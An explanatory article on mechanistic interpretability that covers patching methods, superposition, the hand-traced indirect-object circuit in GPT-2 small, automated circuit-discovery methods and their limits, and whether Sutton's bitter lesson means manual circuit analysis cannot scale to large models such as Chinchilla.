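# The bitter-lesson critique of manual circuit analysis in mechanistic interpretability

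## Background: circuits in transformers and Sutton's bitter lesson

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network computes by studying its internal parts. A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights through repeated small corrections on large amounts of data, so no programmer writes the steps the finished network uses to get from a question to an answer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares the task of explaining a network to trying to turn a compiled program back into readable source code.

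Mechanistic interpretability's early successes came from manual circuit analysis, in which a researcher picks one behaviour of a network, guesses which parts produce it, and designs experiments to test each guess. This takes a lot of expert time, and networks keep growing. Critics draw on *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), an essay in which the computer scientist Rich Sutton argued that general methods which exploit growing computing power eventually outperform methods built on human knowledge. If the same holds for interpretability, manual analysis should give way to techniques that improve as computing power grows.

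### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. Given the unfinished sentence "The Colosseum is in the city of", a competent model completes it with "Rome". The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Models differ in how they split text. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) mention in *PatchLens* that one version of Meta's Llama splits "Colosseum" into four tokens.

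Each token then becomes a vector, a list that can contain thousands of numbers. This vector is the start of the residual stream at that token's position. The model's layers run in sequence, and each one reads from the stream, computes something, and adds the result back. The final stream is therefore the sum of the starting vector and everything the layers have added. Elhage and colleagues describe the stream as a communication channel because it does no processing of its own. Researchers use the word "activation" for the value of the stream at a given layer and position, and for the output of any smaller part of the model.

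Attention heads move information from one position to another. In the example the last token is "of", and the vector there starts out with nothing about the Colosseum in it. A head working at "of" assigns a weight to that token and to every earlier one, combines what it reads from their streams in those proportions, and adds the result to the stream at "of". Write x_j for the stream at position j. The head computes

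- v_j = W_V x_j, the information it reads at each position;
- r_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j, the weighted mixture for position i;
- W_O r_i, the vector it adds to the stream at position i.

The attention weights A_ij determine which positions a head reads from, and the matrices W_V and W_O determine what information it takes from them. The architecture lets a head read only from its own position and earlier ones.

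The other part of each layer is the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on one position at a time and consists of neurons. In its simplest form, a neuron multiplies the numbers in the stream by its own input weights, adds them up, and passes the total through a non-linear function, often ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The neuron then multiplies a fixed vector by the result and adds it to the stream. For example, neurons at the end of "Colosseum" might add a vector that means "located in Rome", and a head in a later layer might copy that information to "of", though real models are messier. A last step turns the stream at "of" into a score for every token in the model's vocabulary, and in this example "Rome" gets the highest score.

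A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway up a 50-layer model, the neurons in the layers below outnumber the stream's dimensions by a hundred to one, and all of them have to pass information through the stream.

### Circuits and the experiments behind them

The word "circuit" comes from work on image recognition. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) drew on thousands of hours studying individual neurons, mainly in an image classifier called InceptionV1. They could trace how the network builds a car detector from detectors for wheels and windows, or a curve detector from detectors for lines and simpler curves. They treated features as the network's basic units. A feature is a direction in the space of a layer's activations, meaning a fixed combination of neurons (or, in the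 simplest case, a single neuron), that represents some property of the input. They defined a circuit as a set of features, often fewer than a dozen, and the weighted connections between them. Researchers who study language models use the word more loosely, for any small group of heads, neurons or other components that together produce one behaviour.

The crudest way to test whether a component belongs to a circuit is ablation. The researcher overwrites the component's activation with zeros, or with its average over many texts, and checks whether the model still shows the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that activations carry many kinds of information at once. In the Colosseum sentence, they carry the fact that the text is English, that it concerns a particular landmark, and that a location is due next. Ablation can damage any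 of these, so a drop in performance does not show which one mattered.

Patching is more selective, because the researcher replaces the activation with one from a different input. To find where the model handles the landmark, Heimersheim and Nanda would proceed like this:

1. Run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its activations.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrite one chosen activation with the saved one.
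3. See how far the scores have moved from "Rome" towards "Paris".
4. Repeat for every component of interest.

Since the two prompts differ only in the landmark, whatever changes the answer is related to the landmark. Pairing the Colosseum prompt with an Italian version of it would instead identify the components that track language. Lincroft and colleagues show a single patch of this kind on a large open model. They took the activation twenty layers up at "Tower" in a prompt about the Eiffel Tower and put it into the Colosseum prompt at the same layer, which changed the prediction from "Rome" to "Paris".

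Patching can run in two directions, which can give different results. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". The circuit has only two components: an attention head that copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer that responds to the combination by raising the score of "Prize". If a researcher runs the intact prompt and overwrites one part at a time with activations from random words, disturbing the head, the neuron or either word breaks the behaviour, so all of them are necessary. If the researcher instead starts from random words and restores one part at a time, only the neuron brings "Prize" back, because restoring the head's output still leaves the wrong word where "Peace" should be. The second experiment alone would therefore miss the head. But when components can stand in for one another,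 restoring parts finds components that overwriting them misses.

These experiments produce a hypothesis about the circuit. Researchers then test its faithfulness, which is how closely the explanation matches what the network computes. They usually patch everything outside the proposed circuit at once, using activations from a wide range of other prompts, and check whether the behaviour remains. If it does, the circuit is enough to produce the behaviour on the prompts tested. This does not show that the circuit is the smallest one that would suffice, or that it would produce the behaviour on other kinds of prompts.

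Some models also have backup heads, which take over when a researcher disables the head that normally does a job. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup compensated for about 70% of the lost effect, so an important head looked less than a third as important as it was. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) describes a mathematical limit of patching one site at a time in idealised networks. Where the connections between sites are linear (plus a constant), the method cannot detect 30% of the dimensions in a space of possible cubic interactions between two sites, or 71.4% with five sites.

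A computer can patch each component in turn without help, but in manual circuit analysis a person chooses the behaviour, the contrasting prompt and the size of the components to patch. Each choice limits what the experiment can find.

### Superposition

Circuit analysis is easiest when each neuron stands for one thing, but many neurons seem to stand for several. Olah and colleagues described a neuron in InceptionV1 that responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and they could find no subtle property that these shared. Such neurons are called polysemantic, and they make circuits very hard to read. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 possible connections, which the researcher cannot consider separately. The problem looked worse in language models. Elhage and colleagues left MLP layers out of most of their 2021 analysis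 and wrote that they had had much less success understanding these layers than understanding attention heads.

The superposition hypothesis is that this happens because a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by letting their representations overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that this can work, and the arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand.

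Suppose a network has two hidden units and has to keep track of three concepts, say tax, tennis and opera. With one unit per concept, one concept has to go. The alternative is to give each concept a direction in the plane, with the three directions 120 degrees apart:

- tax = (1, 0)
- tennis = (−0.5, 0.87)
- opera = (−0.5, −0.87)

The network stores a text about tax as the vector (1, 0). To read a concept back, it takes the dot product of the stored vector and that concept's direction, which means multiplying their first numbers, multiplying their second numbers, and adding the results. This gives 1 for tax and −0.5 each for tennis and opera. The −0.5 values are interference, a false signal caused by the overlap. Because they are negative, ReLU turns them into zero, and the network recovers the right answer exactly. The table shows what happens when several concepts are present together.

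| Concepts present | Stored vector | Readings (tax, tennis, opera) | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Tennis | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Tax and tennis | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When two concepts are present at once, the network recovers each at half strength, and when all three are present, they cancel out. How well the scheme works therefore depends on how often concepts coincide. If each concept appears independently in one text out of a hundred, two or more coincide in only about three texts out of ten thousand, so the network can represent a third concept with very few errors. If each appears independently in half of all texts, the scheme fails half the time.

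Elhage and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained small networks on artificial data. A network with two dimensions and five concepts of unequal importance stored only the two most important when the concepts were common. When the concepts were rare, it stored extra ones at an angle to each other. Without the ReLU, storing more concepts than dimensions was never worthwhile.

A researcher who examines the two hidden units one at a time will find that the second is 0.87 for tennis and −0.87 for opera, while the first changes for all three concepts. Neither unit has a meaning of its own, although the network handles each concept well when it occurs alone. If large models work like this, single neurons are the wrong units to study, and researchers first have to find the directions. That conclusion led much of the field away from neurons and towards methods that learn features from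 a model's activations. Extending the result from the toy network to real ones was always a conjecture, however, and Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear what would generalise. Cammarata disputes the hypothesis itself, arguing in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the best-known examples of it were misreadings.

### Sutton's essay

*The Bitter Lesson* is only a few paragraphs long and contains no experiments. Sutton argues from the history of AI. The cost of a unit of computation has fallen exponentially for decades, yet most researchers work as if the computing power available to them were fixed. If it were, building in what people know about the problem would be one of the few ways to improve a system. But over a period slightly longer than a typical research project, far more computation becomes available, and methods that can use it overtake those that can't.

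Sutton's first example is chess. The methods that defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on massive, deep search through possible moves. This dismayed most computer-chess researchers, who had been trying to exploit human understanding of the game. Some objected that people did not play chess by brute force. The same thing happened in Go about twenty years later. Researchers had put enormous effort into using human knowledge and the game's special features to avoid search, but the programs that succeeded combined large-scale search with learning from games they played against themselves.

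Speech recognition moved away from built-in human knowledge earlier. In a 1970s competition sponsored by DARPA, the US defence research agency, some systems used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Statistical models that did much more computation beat them, and deep learning later used still more computation and even less human knowledge. Early computer vision methods likewise searched for edges, generalised cylinders or hand-designed image features. Modern networks keep only convolution (applying the same small filter all over an image) and a few kinds of invariance, and Sutton notes that they perform much better.

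Sutton sees a common pattern in these cases. Researchers build their own knowledge into a system, which is satisfying and helps in the short term. Progress then levels off, and a breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach, which relies on search and learning, the two methods he thinks can make use of unlimited computation. The lesson is bitter because the approach that succeeds is not the one people preferred. He also argues, more philosophically, that the contents of minds are endlessly complex, so designers should build in only the methods a system needs to discover that complexity for itself.

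Sutton's claim is about which methods perform best in the long run. He says that adding human knowledge "always helps in the short term", and that using knowledge and using computation "need not run counter to each other". In practice, he says, they compete for researchers' time, and knowledge tends to complicate a method in ways that make it harder to scale. His own vision example retains some human design, since people built in convolution.

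Sutton's advice to stop looking for "simple ways to think about the contents of minds" is about what designers should put into a system before it learns, such as ready-made notions of space or objects. Out of context, it sounds like a verdict on interpretability, and it is the closest he comes to saying that people can do without understanding the systems they train. He neither says this nor discusses how anyone should examine a system after it has learned. His examples also have a fairly clear measure of success, since a chess program wins or loses and a speech recogniser gets the words right or wrong. Explanations of neural networks have no equally settled measure, so anyone who applies the lesson to interpretability has to say what would count as success.

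## A circuit traced by hand in GPT-2 small, and the first automated searches

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), one of the best-known manual circuit analyses, studies a single behavior of GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The model has 124 million parameters and 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, which makes it tiny by current standards. The paper traces the computation behind the behavior from the model's output back to its input, and proposes three numerical tests of whether such an explanation is right. The circuit later became a standard test case for programs that search for circuits automatically.

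### The task and how to score it

The behaviour is indirect object identification, or IOI. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small should continue with "Mary", the indirect object, rather than "John", the subject. Wang and colleagues generated such sentences by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects.

They scored the model by its logit difference, which here is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". A logit is the score a model gives a token before converting scores into probabilities, and a difference of d makes "Mary" e^d times as likely as "John". Over 100,000 sentences the difference averaged 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1, and the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend this measure because the effects of most patches add up in logits, whereas probabilities exaggerate effects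 near a threshold.

Patching also needs sentences in which the behaviour is absent. For these, Wang and colleagues used the same templates with three different names, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". No name repeats, so there is no single right answer.

### Path patching

Ordinary patching measures a head's total effect, including its effect through later heads. Wang and colleagues needed to know which heads directly influence which others in order to draw a circuit, so they developed path patching. It tests the connection from one head, the sender, to one or more receivers.

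A receiver can be the model's final output or the query, key or value input of a later head. A head sets its attention weights by comparing a query, computed at the position it writes to, with a key, computed at each position it could read from. The value is the information it then moves. A sender can therefore change where a later head reads from (through the query or key) or what information it moves (through the value).

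The procedure for one sender is as follows:

1. Run the model on the Mary and John sentence and on the three-name sentence, saving the output of every head in both runs.
2. Run the Mary and John sentence again with every head fixed at its saved output, except the sender, which gets its output from the three-name sentence. The MLPs compute as usual.
3. During that run, record what would have arrived at the receiver. Since all the other heads are fixed, any change must have come directly from the sender or through MLPs.
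4. Run the Mary and John sentence a last time, overwrite only the receiver's input with the recorded value, let everything after it compute normally, and read off the logit difference.

A large drop means the connection matters. The first step is done once for all senders, but the later runs must be repeated for each one. Testing all 144 heads against one receiver therefore takes up to 290 runs for each pair of sentences, and Wang and colleagues averaged over more than 200 pairs.

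### Working back from the output

Wang and colleagues began with the final output as the receiver. Three heads, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, sharply lowered the logit difference when patched. The first number is the layer and the second is the head, both counted from zero. On average these heads placed 0.59 of their attention on "Mary", which suggested that they copy whatever name they read. To test this, Wang and colleagues passed names through each head's value and output matrices and then through the model's last step. The name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The researchers called these three heads Name Mover Heads. Two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, lowered the score of the name they read. Wang and colleagues speculate that this keeps the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

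Wang and colleagues next investigated why the Name Movers attend to "Mary" rather than "John". They used path patching with the Name Movers' queries as the receiver and identified four heads in layers 7 and 8. When they patched all four at once, the Name Movers shifted attention from "Mary" to the first "John". The four heads attend mostly to the second "John", and the researchers named them S-Inhibition Heads, where S stands for the subject.

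These heads could be passing on which name was repeated, or where it first appeared. To separate the two, the researchers patched in outputs from sentences that had a different repeated name, or the two opening names in swapped order. The resulting logit differences roughly followed a simple formula:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

In the formula, each signal is 1 when intact and −1 when reversed, and the name signal is 0 when the name is unrelated. The position signal therefore matters more than twice as much as the name signal. The formula's average error was 7% of the original logit difference.

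The position signal comes from earlier heads, by two routes. Duplicate Token Heads attend from the second "John" to the first. Induction Heads produce the signal indirectly. A Previous Token Head first marks the word "went" as coming after "John", and an Induction Head at the second "John" then attends to "went" because of that mark. Induction Heads normally help a model continue a repeated sequence, which here would mean predicting "went", but in this circuit their output indicates the position of the first "John".

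Wang and colleagues found the last group when they removed all three Name Movers to check that they had not missed any. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads had taken over.

| Group | Heads | Role in the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2.2, 4.11 | Mark the word after the first "John" |
| Duplicate Token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Detect that "John" has occurred before, and where |
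| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Detect the same thing through the marked word |
| S-Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Steer the Name Movers away from "John" |
| Name Mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output |
| Negative Name Mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the score of the name they read |
| Backup Name Mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Take over when the Name Movers are missing |

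### Testing the 26 heads

To test faithfulness, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over sentences with three names. The logit difference changed by 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance.

Their second test, completeness, asks whether the circuit includes everything the model uses for the task. The researchers remove the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, and if the circuit is complete, the two should still perform alike. They did when the removed heads were a random set or one whole group. But a search that picked heads one by one to widen the gap found sets whose removal produced a gap of 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. So heads outside the circuit must matter a great deal once certain heads inside it are gone. The sets mixed heads from several groups, and Wang and colleagues could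 not interpret them.

Minimality requires that every head in the circuit be needed. A head passes if restoring it changes the logit difference after the researchers have removed some chosen set of other heads. All 26 heads passed, but some only narrowly. Two of the Backup Name Movers raised the logit difference from 0.41 to 0.45, an increase of about 1% of the original logit difference.

Wang and colleagues also tried a simpler circuit of 13 heads, which left out two whole groups, the backup and negative heads. It came within 0.1 of the full model, closer than the 26-head circuit did, so it would have been the better explanation if judged on faithfulness alone. It did worse than the larger circuit when the researchers removed random sets of heads or whole groups, and the two circuits did about equally badly under the targeted search.

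The explanation could also be used to predict errors. If the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should make it less accurate. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra mention of "John" had no such effect. The researchers concede that someone could have found this weakness without knowing the circuit.

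### Where the researchers used their judgement

People made decisions at nearly every stage. They chose the task, the templates and the three-name comparison. They also chose to study the attention heads but not the MLPs, although the model fails the task if all the MLPs after the first layer are removed. They admit that their cut-off of a 2% effect for counting a head as a backup was arbitrary. The eight heads in that group do not all behave alike, and one mostly copies the wrong name.

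Wang and colleagues labeled the heads by looking at attention patterns, guessing a function and designing an experiment to test the guess. They skipped some of these experiments for lack of time, and they could not explain how the S-Inhibition Heads come to read from the second "John". It was also unclear whether the labels would apply to other models. In a first look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, some heads that directly affected the output did not attend to the two names.

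Other parts of the work were repetitive and so natural to automate. Researchers patched every head, kept the ones with large effects, then moved one step back through the model and did the same again.

### ACDC: removing one connection at a time

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, found the same three steps in several earlier studies. Researchers choose a behaviour, with prompts and a measure for it, and decide how finely to divide the model. Then they patch repeatedly to remove the parts that the behaviour doesn't depend on. The ACDC algorithm (Automatic Circuit DisCovery) automates the third step.

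ACDC treats the model as a graph. Its nodes are components such as heads and MLPs, and an edge runs from each component to every later one that can read its output. GPT-2 small has about 33,000 edges if each head's query, key and value count separately. The algorithm starts with all of them and works from the output towards the input:

1. Take one edge into the current component and replace what it carries with the value from a comparison prompt. Leave all earlier removals in place.
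2. Run the model and compare its predictions with those of the intact model. The usual measure is the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart.
3. If removing the edge has increased the divergence by less than a chosen threshold, leave it out for good. Otherwise put it back.
4. Go on to the next edge, and then to the next component.

In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) traced by hand the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to continue "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. For their headline result, Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC on the same task. It kept 68 edges, all in the hand-traced circuit, and they covered all five of the circuit's component types. But Conmy and colleagues' own encoding of the circuit has 262 edges, so ACDC recovered about a quarter of them.

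The outcome also depended heavily on the settings. The headline run measured the behaviour by a difference in probabilities, at a single threshold. Conmy and colleagues also scored ACDC across a range of thresholds, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the hand-traced circuit and 0.5 is chance. ACDC scored 0.461 with the probability measure and 0.853 with KL divergence.

On the indirect-object task, one run took eight minutes on a single Nvidia A100 chip and kept nine heads, all among Wang and colleagues' 26. It missed the Negative Name Movers. These heads lower the score of the right answer, so keeping them does not help a search maximise the logit difference. Using KL divergence with a much lower threshold recovered them, along with a number of heads that the hand analysis had not reported.

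ACDC also has trouble with backups. Conmy and colleagues show this with a small network that computes 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y), which equals 1 if either x or y is 1. When both are 1, setting x to 0 leaves the output at 1, so ACDC discards x. Setting y to 0 as well changes the output to 0, so ACDC keeps y. The resulting circuit includes only one of the network's two inputs, and which one depends on the order in which ACDC tests them.

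ACDC needs one test per edge, so running it on GPT-2 small takes up to about 33,000 tests, each on a batch of prompts. The number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of components, which makes the method slow on large models.

### Attribution patching: estimating every effect at once

Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed a much cheaper approximation, which began as a project at Anthropic. Instead of patching each activation and running the model again, it estimates the result from gradients. A gradient gives the rate at which the model's score changes as each number inside it changes slightly. If a is an activation and L is the measure of behaviour, then

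effect of patching a ≈ (a_comparison − a_original) · ∂L/∂a

Suppose an edge carries (2, 1) on the original prompt and (0, 1) on the comparison prompt, and the gradient is (1.5, −0.4). Patching the edge changes its value by (−2, 0), so the estimated change in the logit difference is (−2 × 1.5) + (0 × −0.4) = −3. One backward pass, the calculation that training uses to adjust weights, gives the gradients for every edge in the model. The procedure therefore takes two forward passes and one backward pass per pair of prompts, however many edges there are.

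The formula assumes that the effect grows at a constant rate from one activation to the other, but real effects often don't. In the small network above, when x and y are both 1, a slight change to either has no effect, so both gradients are zero. Attribution patching therefore misses both inputs, while ACDC finds one of them.

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the formula to edges and kept those with the highest scores. On the one task where they checked the estimates against real patching, the two correlated weakly (R² = 0.27), and the estimates tended to be about double the measured effects. Yet the method matched the hand-traced circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks. They found this surprising, and suggested using attribution patching to narrow the field before ACDC makes the final selection. They also point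 out that the hand-traced circuits are themselves imperfect, and that behaviours nobody has analysed yet have no such circuits to compare against.

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found two ways attribution patching overlooks important components, and corrected for both. They too propose using the method as a filter before real patching. Another refinement, EAP-IG, takes gradients at several points between the two prompts instead of only at the start. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) uses EAP-IG to look for circuits that track whether a noun refers to something alive. The models it studies have three to four billion parameters, about thirty times as many as GPT-2 small.

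### Circuits by regression

Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, present CircuitLasso, a method that uses no interventions. It runs the model once on each prompt and saves the activations. It then uses Lasso, a form of linear regression that sets most coefficients to zero, to predict each component's activation from those of earlier components. The method draws an edge between two components if the coefficient linking them is nonzero.

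Yin and colleagues tested CircuitLasso on 16 small transformers with known circuits and on the indirect-object task. Its circuits differed from the reference circuits by 3.16 edges on average, against 2.98 for EAP-IG and 3.61 for the simpler edge attribution patching. CircuitLasso took 16.3 seconds per case, EAP-IG 49.1 and edge attribution patching 33.7. Its speed advantage grew when they used features from sparse autoencoders, networks trained to re-express activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. On a model with nine billion parameters, CircuitLasso took 107 seconds and a method based on interventions took 908.

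But regression only finds correlations. One circuit Yin and colleagues drew for GPT-2 small links a feature for hunger and thirst to one for words ending in "-self". They call the link spurious and suggest that the two probably just occur together in the training text. Patching could test such a link, but it would bring back some of the computation that regression avoids.

### How much a circuit depends on the method

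When a search takes this little compute, the harder problem is deciding whether its result is right. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, asked whether two versions of a transformer use the same circuit to predict the next step of short formal proofs. One version was ordinary, and 75% of the other's weights were zero. They listed the ten most important attention heads in each version and divided the number of heads on both lists by the number on at least one. The result was 0.666, about what two lists sharing eight heads would give.

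But many heads had tied scores, and the program broke ties by taking heads in numerical order, which favoured the same heads in both models. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.028. They ask researchers to report the tie-breaking rule along with the type of circuit, the threshold and a random baseline.

The circuit a search finds also depends on the choice of prompts. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, mixed addition problems with questions about which object is in which box. A single circuit found on the mixture had high faithfulness on both tasks, although a circuit found on either task alone failed on the other. Most of the mixed circuit's edges came from one or both of the separate circuits, so the search had probably merged two mechanisms. Rai and colleagues also compared GPT-2 small's circuits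 for seven pairs of indirect-object variants, which differed in such things as the number of people or the sentence structure. In every pair, at least one circuit failed on the other variant's sentences.

Rai and colleagues propose grouping prompts by their attribution scores before the search begins, and they treat the groups as hypotheses to test. This automates part of deciding what counts as one task, which researchers used to do themselves, but a person still has to supply the prompts.

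Choosing a circuit by its faithfulness can also lead to the wrong choice. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared pairs of equal-sized circuits found by ACDC, attribution patching and two related methods. They called a circuit better if it more often gave the same answer as the full model on new prompts. In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method, the worse circuit was rated more faithful by KL divergence.

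Some disagreement is expected, because one score compares whole sets of probabilities and the other compares only final answers. The losses can also be small. In Geng and colleagues' own variations on the indirect-object circuit, when the worse circuit of a pair scored higher on faithfulness, it matched the model's answers 2.75 percentage points less often on average than the better one. But those figures come from replacing the rest of the model with activations from other prompts. When the replacements were zeros, the worse greater-than circuit scored higher on faithfulness in 53.4% of pairs, and it matched the model's answers 25.5 points less often on average.

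This limits how far Sutton's argument applies to circuit search, which lacks chess's clear measure of success. More computing power makes a search better at maximising its faithfulness score, but that helps only as far as the score identifies the right circuit.

### What the search leaves to people

Automated search returns a list of components and connections, but someone must still specify the behaviour. Software has only made this more convenient. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit of methods for finding and testing circuits, lets users add a new task as a short program, about fifty lines long in one case.

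Researchers must also choose how finely to divide the model, and this choice limits what the search can reveal. In a small model that completes Python documentation, earlier researchers had found by hand that one attention head does two different jobs at two positions in the text. Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC without separating positions, to save time, so its output could not show that the head had two jobs.

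Most importantly, the search does not identify what any component does. Conmy and colleagues describe a study of how GPT-2 small completes "So Sarah is a really nice person, isn't" with the right pronoun. ACDC found an unexpected path through the word "is". The researchers then had to examine where the heads on that path were reading from and run more path-patching experiments to work out how the information about gender travels. Others have since tried using language models for this kind of interpretation, but Yin and colleagues still did it by hand. They went through 41 to 59 features per model to decide which ones reflected gender, and the reported running times exclude that work.

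## The argument that hand analysis cannot keep pace with model size

The indirect-object circuit explains how a very small model handles one kind of sentence. Critics of manual circuit analysis conclude that researchers will never get through a large model this way. They seldom set the argument out in full, but it runs roughly as follows:

1. The work of manual analysis grows with the size of the model and the range of things it can do.
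2. Researchers' hours grow slowly, while computation keeps getting cheaper.
3. Methods exist that turn computation into explanations.
4. Effort should therefore move from manual analysis to those methods.

Hand analysis could take more work as models grow, for two reasons. A more capable model has more behaviours to explain, which is hard to dispute. Each behaviour might also be harder to trace in a larger model, but the evidence for that is mixed.

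### An illustration in hours

An invented example shows why the number of behaviours worries people. Suppose a company wants explanations of 10,000 behaviours of its model and employs 100 researchers who each work 2,000 hours a year. The estimates of time per behaviour are loosely based on real projects. Manual analysis of a large model can take many months, so 500 hours, or about three months of one person's time, is a low guess. Anthropic reported in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that people using its newer tools needed a few hours to understand the circuits behind a prompt of only tens of words. Understanding a behaviour usually takes more than one prompt, so the second row of the table assumes twenty.

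| Method | Hours per behaviour | Total hours | Time for 100 researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual analysis | 500 | 5,000,000 | 25 years |
| Newer tools, 20 prompts each | 60 | 600,000 | 3 years |
| Newer tools, 1 prompt each | 3 | 30,000 | 8 weeks |

ACDC, the automated search, took eight minutes to find its version of the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small. At that rate, one chip could run 10,000 searches in 56 days. But searches on a larger model would take far longer, and people would still have to define 10,000 tasks and work out what the components left in each circuit do.

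All these totals depend on the number of behaviours, which nobody knows how to count. Rai and colleagues' variants of the indirect-object task suggest that what looks like one behaviour can be several, so 10,000 may be far too few. But if only a handful of dangerous behaviours matter, even the slowest method might be feasible.

### Multiple-choice questions in Chinchilla

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) applies the standard manual methods to Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters, more than 500 times as many as GPT-2 small. Chinchilla has only about 36 times as many attention heads (5,120 against 144), which matters because researchers patch and inspect heads.

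Lieberum and colleagues studied how Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark covering subjects from high school biology to accounting. To answer, a model has to work out which option is right and then give its letter. The researchers looked only at the second step. A Chinchilla model with 7 billion parameters scored 26% when it had to give the letter, about what guessing would achieve, and 32% when it was scored on the text of the answers. The 70-billion-parameter model scored 68% on letters and 65% on text. So nobody could have studied this behaviour in the smaller model, although the researchers suspect that it appears only in larger models mainly because multiple-choice questions are rare in the training data.

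Their first tool was direct logit attribution. Since every component adds to the residual stream, a researcher can calculate how much each one directly raises or lowers the score of each letter. If f is a component's output, W_U is the matrix that turns the stream into scores, and RMS is the factor by which the model rescales the stream, then the component's contribution is

scores = W_U f / RMS

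Lieberum and colleagues took each component's contribution to the score of the correct letter and subtracted its average contribution to the scores of A, B, C and D. A head that adds 2.0 to the score of B, the right answer, and 0.4 to each of the others has a net effect of 2.0 − 0.8 = 1.2. One run of the model gives this figure for every component, so the method scales easily to large models.

Just 45 components, 32 heads and 13 MLP layers, accounted for 80% of the total positive effect. When the researchers patched all 45 from one question into another, the model mostly gave the letter that was correct for the first question. The heads fell into four rough groups:

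- **Correct Letter** heads attend from the end of the prompt to the label of the right answer and copy it.
- **Uniform** heads attend about equally to all four labels.
- **Single Letter** heads attend mostly to one fixed letter, whether or not it is right.
- **Amplification** heads, the researchers suspect, strengthen information that is already at the end of the prompt.

Other heads, earlier in the circuit, appear to pass information from the correct answer's text to the Correct Letter heads, identifying which answer is right. Lieberum and colleagues had only preliminary evidence for this part of the circuit, and they left most of the earlier computation unexplored. They also had no satisfying explanation for a discrepancy in their results: the two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller effects when patched individually.

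The methods for locating components worked on a model of this size, but finding out what information the components use was harder. Lieberum and colleagues concentrated on the Correct Letter heads, taking queries from the end of the prompt and keys from the four labels. After subtracting the averages, they could compress the queries and keys to three dimensions without losing performance on ordinary questions. In that space, the keys for A, B, C and D formed four clusters arranged as a tetrahedron. This would be expected if the keys mainly record which of the four labels is which, because four points whose average is zero always fit in three dimensions.

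A key could represent a label by its position, such as "second item in the list", which would work for any set of labels, or as a particular letter, such as "B". To find out which, the researchers changed the prompts. Replacing the line breaks with other punctuation or deleting the opening sentence made no significant difference. When they replaced A, B, C and D with random capitals such as O, E, B and P, the compressed heads recovered only a third to a half of the loss, the measure of prediction error. The heads therefore seem to use some information that is general and some that is specific to the usual letters. With the labels 1, 2, 3 and 4, Chinchilla itself did poorly, and the Correct Letter heads seemed to contribute nothing.

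Lieberum and colleagues had hoped to describe each head as a short program that gets the number of the correct item, finds the label with that number, and copies the label. They concluded that this was only a first approximation. It would not reliably predict what happens with an unusual set of labels such as 1, 2, C and D, and a more detailed account would probably have to keep the model's own linear algebra.

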